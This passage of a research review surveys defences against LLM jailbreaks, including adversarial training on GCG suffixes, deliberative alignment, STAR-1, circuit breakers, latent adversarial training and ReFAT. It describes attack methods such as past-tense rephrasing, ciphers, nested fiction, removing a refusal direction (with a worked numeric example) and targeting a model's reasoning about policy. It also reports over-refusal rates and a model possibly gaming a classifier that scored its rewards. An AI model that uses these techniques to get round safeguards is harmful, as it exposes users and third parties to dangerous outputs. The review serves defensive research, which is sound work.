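| Random tokens at the end | GCG at the end | Slightly, and more in small models |
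| GCG at the end | GCG inserted 90% of the way through | Mostly in large models, less in small ones |
| GCG at the end | GCG at the start | Not reliably at any size |

Training against a strong attack protected well against a weaker one, but training against a weak attack protected poorly against a stronger one. After training on random tokens, the weaker attack, small models still failed against GCG, the stronger one, up to 75% of the time, down from over 95%. Large models gained less. A developer who trains on cheap attacks to save money may therefore get little protection against expensive ones.

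The effect of position is more surprising, because the attack at the start of the prompt used the same search method as the one in training. The models may have learned to discount strange text only at the end of a prompt. The result for the start comes from a single training run, because that version of the attack takes a lot of compute. Protection against attacks near the end was partial and also depended on the task. The smallest Qwen model stayed protected on spam, but not on the harder task of choosing the less harmful reply. The experiments didn't test the obvious remedy of training on attacks in several positions.

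### Attacker's and defender's computing

The same experiments let the researchers compare what an attack costs with what the defence costs. For each model, they estimated how much computing an attacker would have to spend on one input to have a 2% chance of success, and how that amount grew as the defender did more adversarial training. On a graph with logarithmic scales the results lay close to straight lines, which corresponds to

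$$A \approx k D^{s}$$

where $A$ is the attacker's computing, $D$ is the defender's, $k$ is a constant and $s$ is the slope of the line. With a slope of 1, doubling the defence would double the cost of an attack. The slope was below 1 for every model size. If it were 0.5, for example, doubling the defence would raise the cost of an attack by only 41%, and the defender would have to spend four times as much to double it. An attacker who doubled their spending whenever the defender did would succeed more and more often. The slope was even lower when the attack differed from the one in training.

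Attacks may still need a lot of compute, and defence may still be worthwhile, because the slope describes how fast the compute for each grows, not which needs more. The defender also trains the model once, while the attacker has to run the attack again for each input. Larger models shifted the lines in the defender's favour, and if that continued, attacking a sufficiently large model could eventually take more compute than defending it. This is a long extrapolation from classifiers with at most 12 billion parameters, and it assumes that the attacker has to search for an attack that works. Somebody who already knows that a model answers harmful questions when they are phrased in the past tense needs almost no compute.

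Howe and colleagues point out that defenders could also use less computing, because GCG is an inefficient way to find training attacks and searching a model's internal representations would take less.

### From short suffixes to long ones

Longer strings of attack text, or suffixes, tend to be more effective, but finding them during training takes more time and memory. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* that training on shorter suffixes can be enough, because the length needed in training grows only with the square root of the attack's length.

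Their proof concerns a greatly simplified transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It has a single layer and lacks the non-linear steps of a real one. Its prompt contains $N$ worked examples of a linear relationship, and it has to predict the answer for a new input with $d$ features. The attacker adds $M$ more examples to the prompt and may shift the inputs of each by a limited amount. The training has $M_{\text{train}}$ such examples per prompt and the test has $M_{\text{test}}$. Under these assumptions, the error under attack is at most

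$$O(d) + O\left(\frac{d^2}{N}\right) + O\left(N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\right)$$

where $O(\cdot)$ leaves out constant factors. Only the last term depends on the attack's length. If $M_{\text{test}}$ becomes four times as large, the top of the fraction grows 16-fold, and doubling $M_{\text{train}}$ cancels this exactly. In the simplified model, a defence that copes with 30 attacked examples would thus need only twice the training length to cope with 120. Because the constants are missing, the theorem can't say how many tokens a real model should train on.

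Fu and colleagues also trained five chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters against GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, then attacked them with suffixes of up to 120 tokens. Training against 20-token suffixes lowered the attack success rate by at least 30% in every experiment. It took 12 to 14 hours per model, and training against 50-token suffixes took about 50% longer.

The correlation between attack success rate and the ratio $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ was above 0.7 for all five models under GCG. This supports the practical advice but is weak evidence for the square root, because any rule in which longer attack suffixes are more dangerous and longer training suffixes are more protective would produce a positive correlation. The pattern was less regular with suffixes from other methods. For Llama 3 8B, the correlation was 0.0 under GCQ. Two other methods almost never worked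 after the training, whatever the suffix length.

The team also tried PAIR and DeepInception, two attacks that use no suffix. DeepInception wraps a request in nested fiction. The columns give the length of the training suffixes.

| Attack and model | No adversarial training | 5 tokens | 20 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Vicuna 7B | 84% | 53% | 42% | 55% |
| PAIR, Qwen2.5 7B | 71% | 20% | 25% | 26% |
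| DeepInception, Vicuna 7B | 76% | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepInception, Qwen2.5 7B | 89% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

This is more protection than mismatched generalisation alone would suggest, since a story within a story looks nothing like a string of random tokens. Training on longer suffixes didn't help against PAIR, and with only 100 test requests, the differences between PAIR's last three columns could easily be chance. The team measured usefulness by the quality of ordinary answers, which might not have revealed a new tendency to refuse anything that looks odd. That tendency could account for some of the protection, but it would help less against PAIR, whose prompts read more naturally, and hardly at all against a plain question in the past tense.

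### Preference training and fine-tuning under attack

Bianchi and colleagues included no attacks in their training, yet a few hundred safety examples made their models refuse most plain harmful requests. In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) tested how well such models resist GCG. They compared models made safe only by supervised fine-tuning with models that also had preference training, such as the chat versions of Llama 2.

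One of the fine-tuned models was a base version of Llama 2 7B trained on Bianchi and colleagues' data. On plain harmful requests, it was almost as safe as the preference-trained models. But after 100 search steps, the GCG attack had raised the share of harmful answers by at least 40 percentage points for the fine-tuned models, and not at all for the preference-trained Llama 2 7B Chat and Starling 7B. Against the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, even a search of up to 24 hours raised that share by only 4 points on average.

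The attack generalised better than the defence. Meade and colleagues developed each suffix on 25 requests. Against fine-tuned models, the suffixes also worked on new requests about other subjects, including hate speech.

Fine-tuning a model on a robust model's answers didn't make it robust to attack. The team fine-tuned the base Llama 2 7B on ordinary conversations with replies from Llama 2 7B Chat. The resulting model refused plain harmful requests about as often as the preference-trained models did, but the GCG attack broke it quickly. Many developers save money by training on refusals from a stronger model, but this result suggests that their models may not gain its resistance to attack.

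The evidence that preference training itself makes a model robust is weak. The well-known preference-trained models were also trained on much more data than the others, and several of their developers had people attack the models extensively and improved them in response. In the one controlled comparison, the same 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained on the same dataset, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with DPO, and GCG broke both versions equally fast. Meade and colleagues suggest that the model may have been too small or the data too limited for DPO to work well. They may be right, but there is still no direct evidence that preference training, rather than the extra data and effort, made the well-known models robust. Meade and colleagues also claim only that GCG rarely found a working suffix for the robust models, not that none exists.

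### Which changes the protection survives

Adversarial training protects best when a new attack works like the old one and puts its text in the same part of the prompt. Giving the attack more search steps, a weaker search method or a longer suffix makes little difference against a well-trained model. Moving the attack text slightly is a problem mainly for small models, but moving it to the start of the prompt defeats the protection. Protection against other styles of attack varies. Suffix training stopped DeepInception entirely and more than halved PAIR's success against Qwen, but questions rephrased in the past tense still succeeded against R2D2 most of the time.

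A numerical measure of how much attacks differ could help developers predict which ones a defence won't stop. *On distance-dependent jailbreak refusal training* (Wang, 2026), a seminar talk, describes an experiment to look for one. The experiment fine-tunes three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on subsets of WildJailbreak, using 47 prompts that have many close neighbours in the dataset. It then tests refusal on 2,999 other prompts at varying distances, calculated from each model's own embeddings.

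If refusal declined steadily with distance, a developer could estimate which untried attacks a training set leaves uncovered. The past-tense results suggest caution, though. A question and its past-tense version share a subject and most of their words, so they may well be close together by such a measure, yet GPT-4o refused the first and answered the second.

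## Does teaching a model to reason about rules generalise better than teaching it to refuse?

A model that refuses a question but answers it when it is rephrased in the past tense has probably learned to refuse certain wordings rather than certain harms. Ordinary refusal training can easily cause this, because its examples show what to refuse but not why. One proposed remedy is to teach the reason as well. A model that has learned a rule against helping people evade the police could then apply it to a request in a cipher or another language, even if its training contained neither.

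OpenAI applied this idea to its o-series models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, by teaching them the text of the rules. Its paper *Deliberative alignment* (2024) argues that a model trained only on labelled examples has to work out the rules behind them, which takes more data and leads to mistakes on borderline requests. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers also start from written rules, but use them only to generate examples.

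### How deliberative alignment works

The method starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful but not trained on any safety data. OpenAI takes prompts sorted by safety category and puts the relevant part of its policy in front of each one. The model then writes a chain of thought that refers to the policy, followed by an answer. A reward model, which also has access to the policy, scores the results, and OpenAI filters out the poor ones.

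OpenAI then deletes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining examples, so the model has to learn both the rules and how to apply them. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, the same reward model scores new answers, which trains the model to use its reasoning more effectively. People write the policy but don't have to write or label any answers.

OpenAI illustrates the result with a request in ROT13, a simple letter-shifting cipher. The user wants a payment method that the police can't trace, to use for a porn site. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the message, checks the request against the policy on helping people break the law, and refuses. This suggests how reasoning could narrow the mismatch that Wei and colleagues described between a model's abilities and its safety training. Once the model has decoded the message, it has a plain request, which its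 safety training covers well.

One chosen example can't show how often this works. The announcement reports strong generalisation to out-of-distribution scenarios but gives no success rates for unseen encodings or languages. It also reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at both refusing jailbreaks and answering harmless prompts. But those models differ from o1 in much more than their safety training. The past-tense attack, however, worked on o1-preview, an early o-series model, almost as often as on GPT-4o.

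### A thousand examples with reasoning

OpenAI's training data is private, so other researchers have built their own. For *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) collected 529,816 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, which left 40,961. They wrote a policy for each of eight harm categories and had DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, answer every request with the matching policy in its prompt. GPT-4o scored the responses for safety, use of the right rules and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 got full marks on all three.

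To cut these to 1,000 without losing variety, the team gave each example a discard score:

$$P_{\text{discard}} = p_s \cdot p_c$$

Here $p_s$ is the share of the dataset that comes from the example's source, and $p_c$ is the share in its harm category. The score is zero unless both shares are at least average. The team repeatedly removed the example with the highest score, which thinned out the most crowded combinations of source and category.

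Fine-tuning five reasoning models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on the 1,000 examples raised the average share of safe answers across four tests from 54% to 94%. The attack success rate (ASR) on WildJailbreak, the only one of the four tests made up of jailbreaks, fell from 45% to 10%. Scores on mathematics, coding and knowledge tests fell by about one percentage point.

The models had a lot of room to improve. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2025) describes how reasoning training often makes models less safe. The 7-billion-parameter model started with only 45% safe answers, compared with 81% for the ordinary chat version of Qwen2.5 at that size.

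Wang, Tu and colleagues also compared their data with an earlier set of 40,000 examples from *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which was built for reasoning models. Those examples also contain reasoning, but it doesn't cite a policy. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Training set | Examples | Unsafe answers, average of four tests | ASR, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
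| None | 0 | 54.6% | 50.0% |
| SafeChain, random | 1,000 | 32.9% | 36.4% |
| SafeChain, all | 40,000 | 29.4% | 30.8% |
| STAR-1, lower-scoring | 1,000 | 16.1% | 26.0% |
| STAR-1, top-scoring | 1,000 | 6.7% | 12.4% |

Adding 39,000 SafeChain examples lowered the average unsafe rate by 3.5 percentage points, while replacing lower-scoring STAR-1 examples with top-scoring ones lowered it by 9.4. Wang, Tu and colleagues attribute STAR-1's lead over SafeChain to its reasoning about policies. But the two datasets also contain different requests and answers, so the comparison can't show how much the policies contributed.

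Training on STAR-1 also makes models refuse harmless requests more often. Two models trained on it refused about 31% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. After the team added up to 915 harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones, that rate fell to 22%, but the share of unsafe answers on the safety tests rose from 6% to about 10%.

### The same examples without the reasoning

To isolate the effect of reasoning, researchers need to compare training on the same requests and answers with and without the reasoning. Wang, Tu and colleagues did this with STAR-1's 1,000 examples, training three reasoning models and three ordinary chat models on each version. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on WildJailbreak's 250 test prompts.

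| Model | Before training | With reasoning | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model, Qwen 1.5B | 46.8% | 15.2% | 36.8% |
| Reasoning model, Qwen 7B | 50.0% | 12.4% | 33.6% |
| Reasoning model, Llama 8B | 46.8% | 7.2% | 17.2% |
| Chat model, Qwen 1.5B | 39.6% | 10.4% | 7.2% |
| Chat model, Qwen 7B | 42.8% | 11.2% | 5.2% |
| Chat model, Llama 8B | 26.8% | 12.8% | 0.4% |

Reasoning helped all three reasoning models a lot, but the chat models did better without it. The difference was 31 prompts for Llama and only eight for the smallest chat model, where it could easily be chance.

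Learning the reason for a refusal does not seem to help every model generalise, since the chat models did not benefit. Training may simply work best in the format a model already uses, which would explain both halves of the table. A reasoning model trained only on answers sees no examples of safe reasoning, while a chat model trained on reasoning has to learn a new way of answering at the same time. Wang, Tu and colleagues also suspect that the unfamiliar format disrupts chat models' existing safety training.

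The team also didn't report over-refusal for each version, so Llama's 0.4% may partly reflect a greater tendency to refuse everything. DeepSeek-R1 wrote all the answers after reasoning about the policy, so even the answers-only version may have benefited from that reasoning.

### Looking up the rules

A model may not need to memorise rules if it can read them when a request requires them. In *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3 models a tool for searching a document of 107 safety rules in 21 categories. The model decides whether to search, then reasons about whether any rules it finds apply.

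The team first tried this without adding any safety training. They then fine-tuned the models on about 3,500 examples, which a much larger Qwen model wrote and Claude 4.5 Haiku cleaned up. Two sevenths of the examples were harmful requests. The rest were harmless requests that sound sensitive, some answered with a lookup and some without. After that, the team used reinforcement learning to reward the models for safe answers and for helping with harmless requests.

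| Version of Qwen3 8B | ASR, WildJailbreak | Over-refusal, average of five tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 67.5% | 5.1% |
| One-sentence safety reminder in the prompt | 39.8% | 12.7% |
| Rule lookup, no added training | 9.2% | 22.7% |
| STAR-1 | 21.9% | 18.9% |
| Rule lookup, fine-tuned | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| Rule lookup, fine-tuned, then reinforcement learning | 3.1% | 4.3% |

Without any new harmful examples, access to the rules alone made the model safer than training on STAR-1 did. Fine-tuning hardly changed the attack success rate but lowered over-refusal, so examples seem to matter here mainly for teaching the model when a rule doesn't apply. For instance, one harmless test prompt was about how to beat one's wife at checkers. A model trained on STAR-1 with all its added harmless examples matched the prompt to the harassment policy and refused, while the lookup model gave advice on strategy.

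During reinforcement learning, the model tended to look up rules for almost everything. When the team charged a small penalty for each lookup on sensitive but harmless prompts, the model stopped consulting the rules for them within 50 training steps. Instead, they gave more weight to whichever behaviour was rarer in a group of answers to the same prompt. Before scaling and limits, the weight is

$$w = \left(\frac{G}{N}\right)^{0.5}$$

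where $G$ is the number of answers in the group and $N$ is the number that made the same choice about looking up rules. If six of eight answers used the tool, each of the other two would count about 1.7 times as much as each of the six. This lowered the lookup rate by about 10% compared with standard reinforcement learning.

The final row of the table probably overstates how well the method works. Qwen3Guard, the guard classifier, both supplied rewards during training and scored the tests, so the model may have learned to give some responses that the classifier wrongly approves. The sensitive training prompts also came from OR-Bench, and over-refusal fell most on that benchmark's hard set, from 43.8% to 5.2%. On XSTest, which came from another source, it fell from 12.4% to 5.6%.

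### Learning from a copy that has the rules

The examples in STAR-1 and the lookup study came from larger models, so some of their benefit could come from a better teacher. *EOPSA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using the same model as teacher and student. Only the teacher's prompt includes guidelines on refusing. As in SafeSteer, the student writes a response and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's.

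Guidelines in the prompt change a model's style as well as its safety, so Liu and colleagues train only on selected positions. These are places where the student's most likely word and the teacher's differ in a way that concerns safety, such as "make" becoming "check", or "The" becoming "Wait". For each response, training lowers

$$\frac{1}{|K|} \sum_{i \in K} \sum_v p_t(v) \log \frac{p_t(v)}{p_s(v)}$$

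where $K$ is the set of selected positions, and $p_t(v)$ and $p_s(v)$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token $v$. The responses averaged only about seven such positions for Qwen3 1.7B, the smallest model tested.

Training on at most 6,400 prompts from SafeChain lowered the small Qwen model's attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 48.8% to 12.0%, compared with 18.4% for STAR-1. Over-refusal averaged 6.2%, against 22.8% for STAR-1. On a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, over-refusal rose to 14.6%, still half of STAR-1's.

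The model may have learned very little about the rules. When the researchers trained only on words that begin a check for risk, fewer than one per response on average, the share of safe answers across four tests rose from 54% to 89%, compared with 91% for the full method. Training only on commas and words such as "the" still raised the share to 76%. The training seems to have prompted the model to use its existing knowledge of harm more than it taught the model a policy. Similarly, a single example was enough to restore refusal in damaged models.

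### Training on the parts of an attack

A model can also learn to reason about how attacks work. Pu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface-Level Detection*, broke down 13 jailbreak techniques into 21 "meta-operations", such as replacing words or translating the text. Their training examples teach a model to look at a prompt as a whole, inspect any suspicious parts for these operations, infer the real request and then respond.

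After fine-tuning, the team used reinforcement learning to encourage the model to find operations that aren't on the list. The basic reward is one point for a correct result and one for consistent reasoning. If the model names a new operation, it also gets a bonus that grows with its uncertainty over the words it used. A cap keeps the bonus smaller than the basic reward after scaling.

The "seen" test attacks rely largely on the 21 operations. The "unseen" attacks are four newer ones that use other operations, including FlipAttack, which scrambles the order of the text. The table shows the average attack success rate (ASR) against Qwen2.5 7B on JailbreakBench requests, as judged by GPT-4o. The seen attacks in the table are ReNeLLM and CodeAttack.

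| Training | ASR, two seen attacks | ASR, four unseen attacks | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 91.7% | 5.4 points |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning | 3.9% | 24.6% | 20.7 points |
| Plus standard reinforcement learning | 1.7% | 14.9% | 13.2 points |
| Plus the bonus for new operations | 1.0% | 4.2% | 3.2 points |

Fine-tuning on reasoning carried over well, since it removed almost three quarters of the original ASR on unseen attacks. But it still left the model about six times as vulnerable to them as to the seen ones. Most of the remaining improvement came from reinforcement learning. (The last row uses the paper's main results, because its breakdown by training stage repeats the figures for a Llama model there.)

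The benefit also depended on which operations the model had trained on. In another experiment, the team took operations from two or three of five attacks and tested the model on the others. Operations from ReNeLLM and CodeAttack protected particularly well against unseen attacks, while those from PAIR and FlipAttack protected less. Pu and colleagues suggest that this is because ReNeLLM and CodeAttack hide a request inside another task, as one of the test attacks does, whereas FlipAttack adds noise, which has little in common with the other methods. If so, a model taught to reason can resist attacks that are less like those it trained on, but its protection still depends on some similarity.

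Reasoning doesn't guarantee good generalisation either. Pu and colleagues tested two other reasoning-based defences, R2D and STAIR, which let through 29% and 48% of the unseen attacks on the same model. SafeDecoding, which changes how the model chooses its next words without using reasoning, let through 10%. The team didn't train a comparison model on the same prompts with plain refusals, so we can't tell from their results how much of the benefit came from the reasoning and how much from the attack examples.

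### When reasoning costs more or goes wrong

Reasoning slows a model down. In Pu and colleagues' tests, R2D made Qwen2.5 7B take 1.9 times as long per token, though their own method added only about 14%. Their method also reduced over-refusal on OR-Bench from 15% to 8%, so reasoning about harm doesn't have to make a model more cautious with harmless prompts.

More reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model safer. *SafeChain* found that long chains of thought did not reliably improve safety, and that every alternative thinking strategy tested gave safer results than the models' default. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Really Reduce Harmfulness from Jailbreaking?* (Lu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) argues from theory that reasoning can either reduce or increase the harm from a jailbreak, and uses this analysis to design a new attack.

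A train of thought can also commit a model to a harmful answer. Liu and colleagues had their teacher take over partway through responses by the untrained student. The teacher reached a safe ending at least 75% of the time when it took over after 128 tokens, but not after 256. It had its guidelines in the prompt throughout, so its failures came from the text it had to continue. After the student had trained for 50 steps, the teacher could take over after 1,024 tokens and still reach the 75% threshold.

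Rules learned in English may not carry over fully to other languages. A small experiment in BlueDot's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"* extended STAR-1 to several languages and found that translating both the prompts and the reasoning worked better than training in English alone. This is evidence against the strongest version of the hypothesis, that a model that learns the reason for a rule in one language can use it in any language.

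Using a stronger model as the teacher isn't enough either. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, researchers fine-tuned three smaller models on refusals from OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini, using about 28,000 multilingual jailbreak prompts. Jailbreak success rates then rose for all three, by up to 16.6 percentage points. Removing refusals of borderline requests from the training data reduced the increase and sometimes reversed it. The smaller models were trained on o1-mini's answers without its reasoning. The researchers didn't test training with the reasoning included, so their results don't show whether that would have helped.

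Most of these tests also use jailbreaks that people developed against models without this kind of training. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made this point in *On Deliberative Alignment* and expected new attacks to target the model's train of thought. An attacker who knows that a model checks requests against a policy can try to convince it that the policy allows the request, rather than just rewriting the request in a cipher or another tense.

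## Do methods that act on internal representations need fewer attack examples?

A harmful request written in a cipher looks very different from one placed inside a story, so a defence that learns from text may need examples of both. The two requests' effects inside the model may be more similar. If many jailbreaks work by weakening the same internal signal of harm, a developer could protect that signal without collecting an example of each attack.

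### What it means to remove a direction

At each layer, a model's activation for a token is a list of thousands of numbers. This list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction is one way of moving through that space. SafeSteer makes a model refuse by adding a refusal direction to its activations. An attacker with access to the activations can remove that direction.

Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, find the direction by averaging. They take the average activation for 500 harmful prompts and subtract the average for 500 harmless ones. Dividing the result by its own length gives a direction $\hat r$ with a length of 1. To remove the direction from an activation $h$, they change it to

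$$h' = h - (\hat r \cdot h)\,\hat r + m\,\hat r$$

The dot product $\hat r \cdot h$ multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds up the results. It measures how far $h$ lies along the direction, and $m$ is its average over harmless prompts.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, averaging (6, 8) for harmful prompts and (3, 4) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so $\hat r$ is (0.6, 0.8). A request for bomb-making instructions has the activation (10, 5). It scores $0.6 \times 10 + 0.8 \times 5 = 10$ along the direction, the same as the average harmful prompt. Subtracting $10\hat r$, or (6, 8), leaves (4, −3), which scores zero. Harmless prompts score 5 on average, so the last step adds $5\hat r$, or (3, 4), and gives (7, 1).

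The request now looks like an ordinary prompt by this one measure. The rest of the activation, (4, −3), is unchanged, so it still contains the information the model needs to answer.

### Do real jailbreaks do the same thing?

Yu and colleagues ran four kinds of attack on the chat versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, using 400 harmful requests. The attacks were GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN (which evolves prompts by trial and error) and a set of human-written templates. For the attacks that succeeded, the team measured how disguising the request shifted the average activation. All four kinds shifted it away from the refusal direction, far more than chance would explain.

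To test whether this movement causes the jailbreaks, the researchers reran the successful ones while holding each activation's score along the refusal direction at its average for plain harmful requests. Success rates fell sharply for all four attacks, and the models wrote as well as before. So in these models, four very different attacks all depended on lowering the same score.

### Circuit breakers

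An early defence of this kind disrupts the model's production of harmful text, whatever prompt led to it. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, train the model to lower

$$c_s \max\left(0, \cos(h_{\text{old}}(x_s), h_{\text{new}}(x_s))\right) + c_r \left\lVert h_{\text{old}}(x_r) - h_{\text{new}}(x_r) \right\rVert$$

$h_{\text{old}}$ is the activation in a frozen copy of the original model, and $h_{\text{new}}$ is the activation in the model being trained. The first term applies to harmful text $x_s$ and reaches zero once the new activation is at right angles to the old one, so that it no longer supports a harmful answer. The second term applies to ordinary text $x_r$ and keeps its activations as they were. Training starts with all the weight on the first term and gradually shifts weight to the second until the two weights, $c_s$ and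 $c_r$, are equal.

Each harmful example contains a request and a harmful answer, both written by a language model without safety training. For models that already refuse, the team also included harmful answers without the requests, because seeing the request would have made the model refuse instead of entering the harmful state they wanted to change. The training data contained no jailbreaks. Training took 20 minutes on one chip and ran for 150 steps with 16 examples per batch, so it used at most 2,400 harmful examples.

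The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) before and after training. It includes R2D2, which is also a version of Mistral.

| Attack | Mistral 7B | R2D2 | Mistral 7B, circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
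| Forced opening | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Translation | 34.1% | 4.7% | 7.3% | 19.3% | 3.5% |

R2D2 did slightly better against GCG, the attack it had trained on, but PAIR still succeeded against it 60% of the time. Circuit breakers protected Mistral much better against PAIR and forced openings without training on any of these attacks. They also caused less over-refusal, raising Mistral's refusal rate on 500 ordinary WildChat requests from 2.0% to 3.4%, compared with a rate of 10.6% for R2D2. However, the developers had chosen the circuit breakers' training settings using attacks from HarmBench's validation set, so the attacks weren't entirely new to them.

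Protection carried over less reliably to new topics. The researchers split the training data into six categories of harm and trained a separate model on each. Every model resisted attacks well in its own category, but its resistance in other categories depended on how closely they were related to the one it was trained on. Training on the broad category "harmful and illegal activities" protected more widely than training on cybercrime.

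Models given ordinary refusal training usually handled harmful requests on new topics better than requests disguised in new ways. Circuit breakers may reverse this pattern because their training uses harmful answers. Two differently disguised requests can lead to the same answer, whereas instructions for fraud have little in common with instructions for making a weapon. A developer using circuit breakers might therefore need training examples that cover fewer kinds of attack but more kinds of harm.

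A month later, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) showed that one of the original tests had been too easy. The test was an embedding attack, in which the attacker replaces some of the input tokens with freely chosen numbers that needn't correspond to any words. Zou and colleagues had reported success rates of 16% for Mistral and 10% for Llama, but Schwinn reached 100% after a few simple changes to the attack. The attacker must be able to run the model on their own computer, so the result may not apply to people typing into a chat window. It does show that the model could still produce harmful answers after the training.

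### Latent adversarial training

Adversarial training normally searches for attack text, which is slow. Latent adversarial training searches for harmful changes to the activations instead. In the version by Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, each example has a harmful request $x$, a safe answer $s$ and an unsafe answer $u$. An inner step looks for the change $\delta$, up to a maximum size $\varepsilon$, that does most to make the model prefer the unsafe answer:

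$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} \left[-\log P(u \mid x, \delta) - \log\left(1 - P(s \mid x, \delta)\right)\right]$$

An outer step then trains the model to give the safe answer despite that change, by lowering

$$-\log P(s \mid x, \delta^*) - \log\left(1 - P(u \mid x, \delta^*)\right)$$

The team makes these changes at four layers and also trains on ordinary conversations to keep the model useful. The search runs against the current version of the model, so the same request can produce a new attack each time it appears in training.

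Language models wrote the requests and both sets of answers. The paper's description of this dataset doesn't give its size, but the team used the same data for ordinary refusal training, so the two methods can be compared fairly. On Llama 3 8B, forced openings succeeded 49% of the time before any extra training, 14% after refusal training and 7% after latent adversarial training. For PAIR, the rates were 9%, 14% and 3%. Latent adversarial training therefore made the model more robust than refusal training did with the same examples, although some of the gain may come from changes the team made to the token embeddings at the same time.

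The method took about nine times as much computing as refusal training. In a comparison on Llama 2, it took less than 1/700 as much computing as R2D2's adversarial training and was at least as robust on nearly every measure. The researchers still found ways to jailbreak their Llama 3 model by hand.

Yu and colleagues later tested the published Llama 3 model by removing its refusal direction. This attack succeeded 45% of the time, compared with 53% for the original Llama 3, so latent adversarial training hardly helped. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) reports that the method concentrates refusal in two main components of the activations more than ordinary safety fine-tuning does. This could make refusal easier to remove for someone who can edit the activations.

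### Training with the refusal direction removed

The method that Yu and colleagues propose, refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), replaces the search for a harmful change with the removal of the refusal direction. For a harmful request $x$ with the refusal $y$, training lowers

$$-p \log P(y \mid x, \text{direction removed}) - (1-p) \log P(y \mid x)$$

where $p$ is the share of the time that the direction is missing. To refuse without it, the model has to use other evidence that the request is harmful. Since the direction shifts as the model learns, the team recalculates it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. Once training is over, the model runs normally with nothing removed.

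The researchers trained models on 5,000 harmful requests from the circuit-breaker dataset, 5,000 ordinary ones and 150 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. They also trained models on the same examples without removing the direction. The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over three judges.

| Attack | Llama 3 8B | Refusal training | ReFAT | Mistral 7B | Refusal training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
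| GCG | 27.1% | 28.3% | 13.3% | 63.5% | 57.5% | 16.6% |
| PAIR | 29.9% | 29.1% | 11.5% | 69.7% | 43.4% | 21.8% |
| Templates by people | 7.1% | 7.2% | 5.5% | 72.9% | 15.3% | 6.5% |
| Direction removed | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |

Refusal training on thousands of examples did not make Llama more resistant to GCG or PAIR, while ReFAT more than halved the success rates of both attacks with the same examples. This is the clearest evidence here that working on activations can improve sample efficiency. Three of the four attacks tested were absent from training, but ReFAT trains the model on exactly the change that the fourth makes. The model's general abilities and its willingness to answer harmless prompts hardly changed. ReFAT added about half as many passes through the model as refusal training takes in total, and none of the added passes were backward passes, which take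 the most compute.

Some GCG suffixes still worked, often by getting the model to reply in Italian or in very casual English. Yu and colleagues suggest that the prompts used to calculate the refusal direction were too uniform, and they recommend more varied ones. So the method seems to need prompts written in many different ways, even though it can work without examples of attacks.

### Defences that use few jailbreaks or none

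A defence can also leave the model's weights unchanged and track how each prompt's activations change from layer to layer. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses 800 harmless prompts and 800 plain harmful requests as references. For each new prompt, the method ranks all 1,600 references at every layer by how close their activations are to the new prompt's, then records the average rank of the ten nearest harmless prompts.

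If the ten closest reference prompts are all harmless, the average rank is 5.5, the lowest possible. If 30 harmful requests are closer than any harmless prompt, the average is at least 35.5. Harmless prompts tend to have low averages at every layer. Jailbreaks often start closer to the harmful requests and move towards the harmless prompts in later layers. A simple program learns the usual pattern for harmless prompts and flags anything that departs from it, so the detector never trains on a jailbreak.

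The team tested the detector on ten attacks against four models. On average, it had about a 94% chance of rating a random jailbreak as more suspicious than a random harmless prompt, compared with 50% for guessing. It did better than seven other detectors in 31 of the 40 combinations of attack and model.

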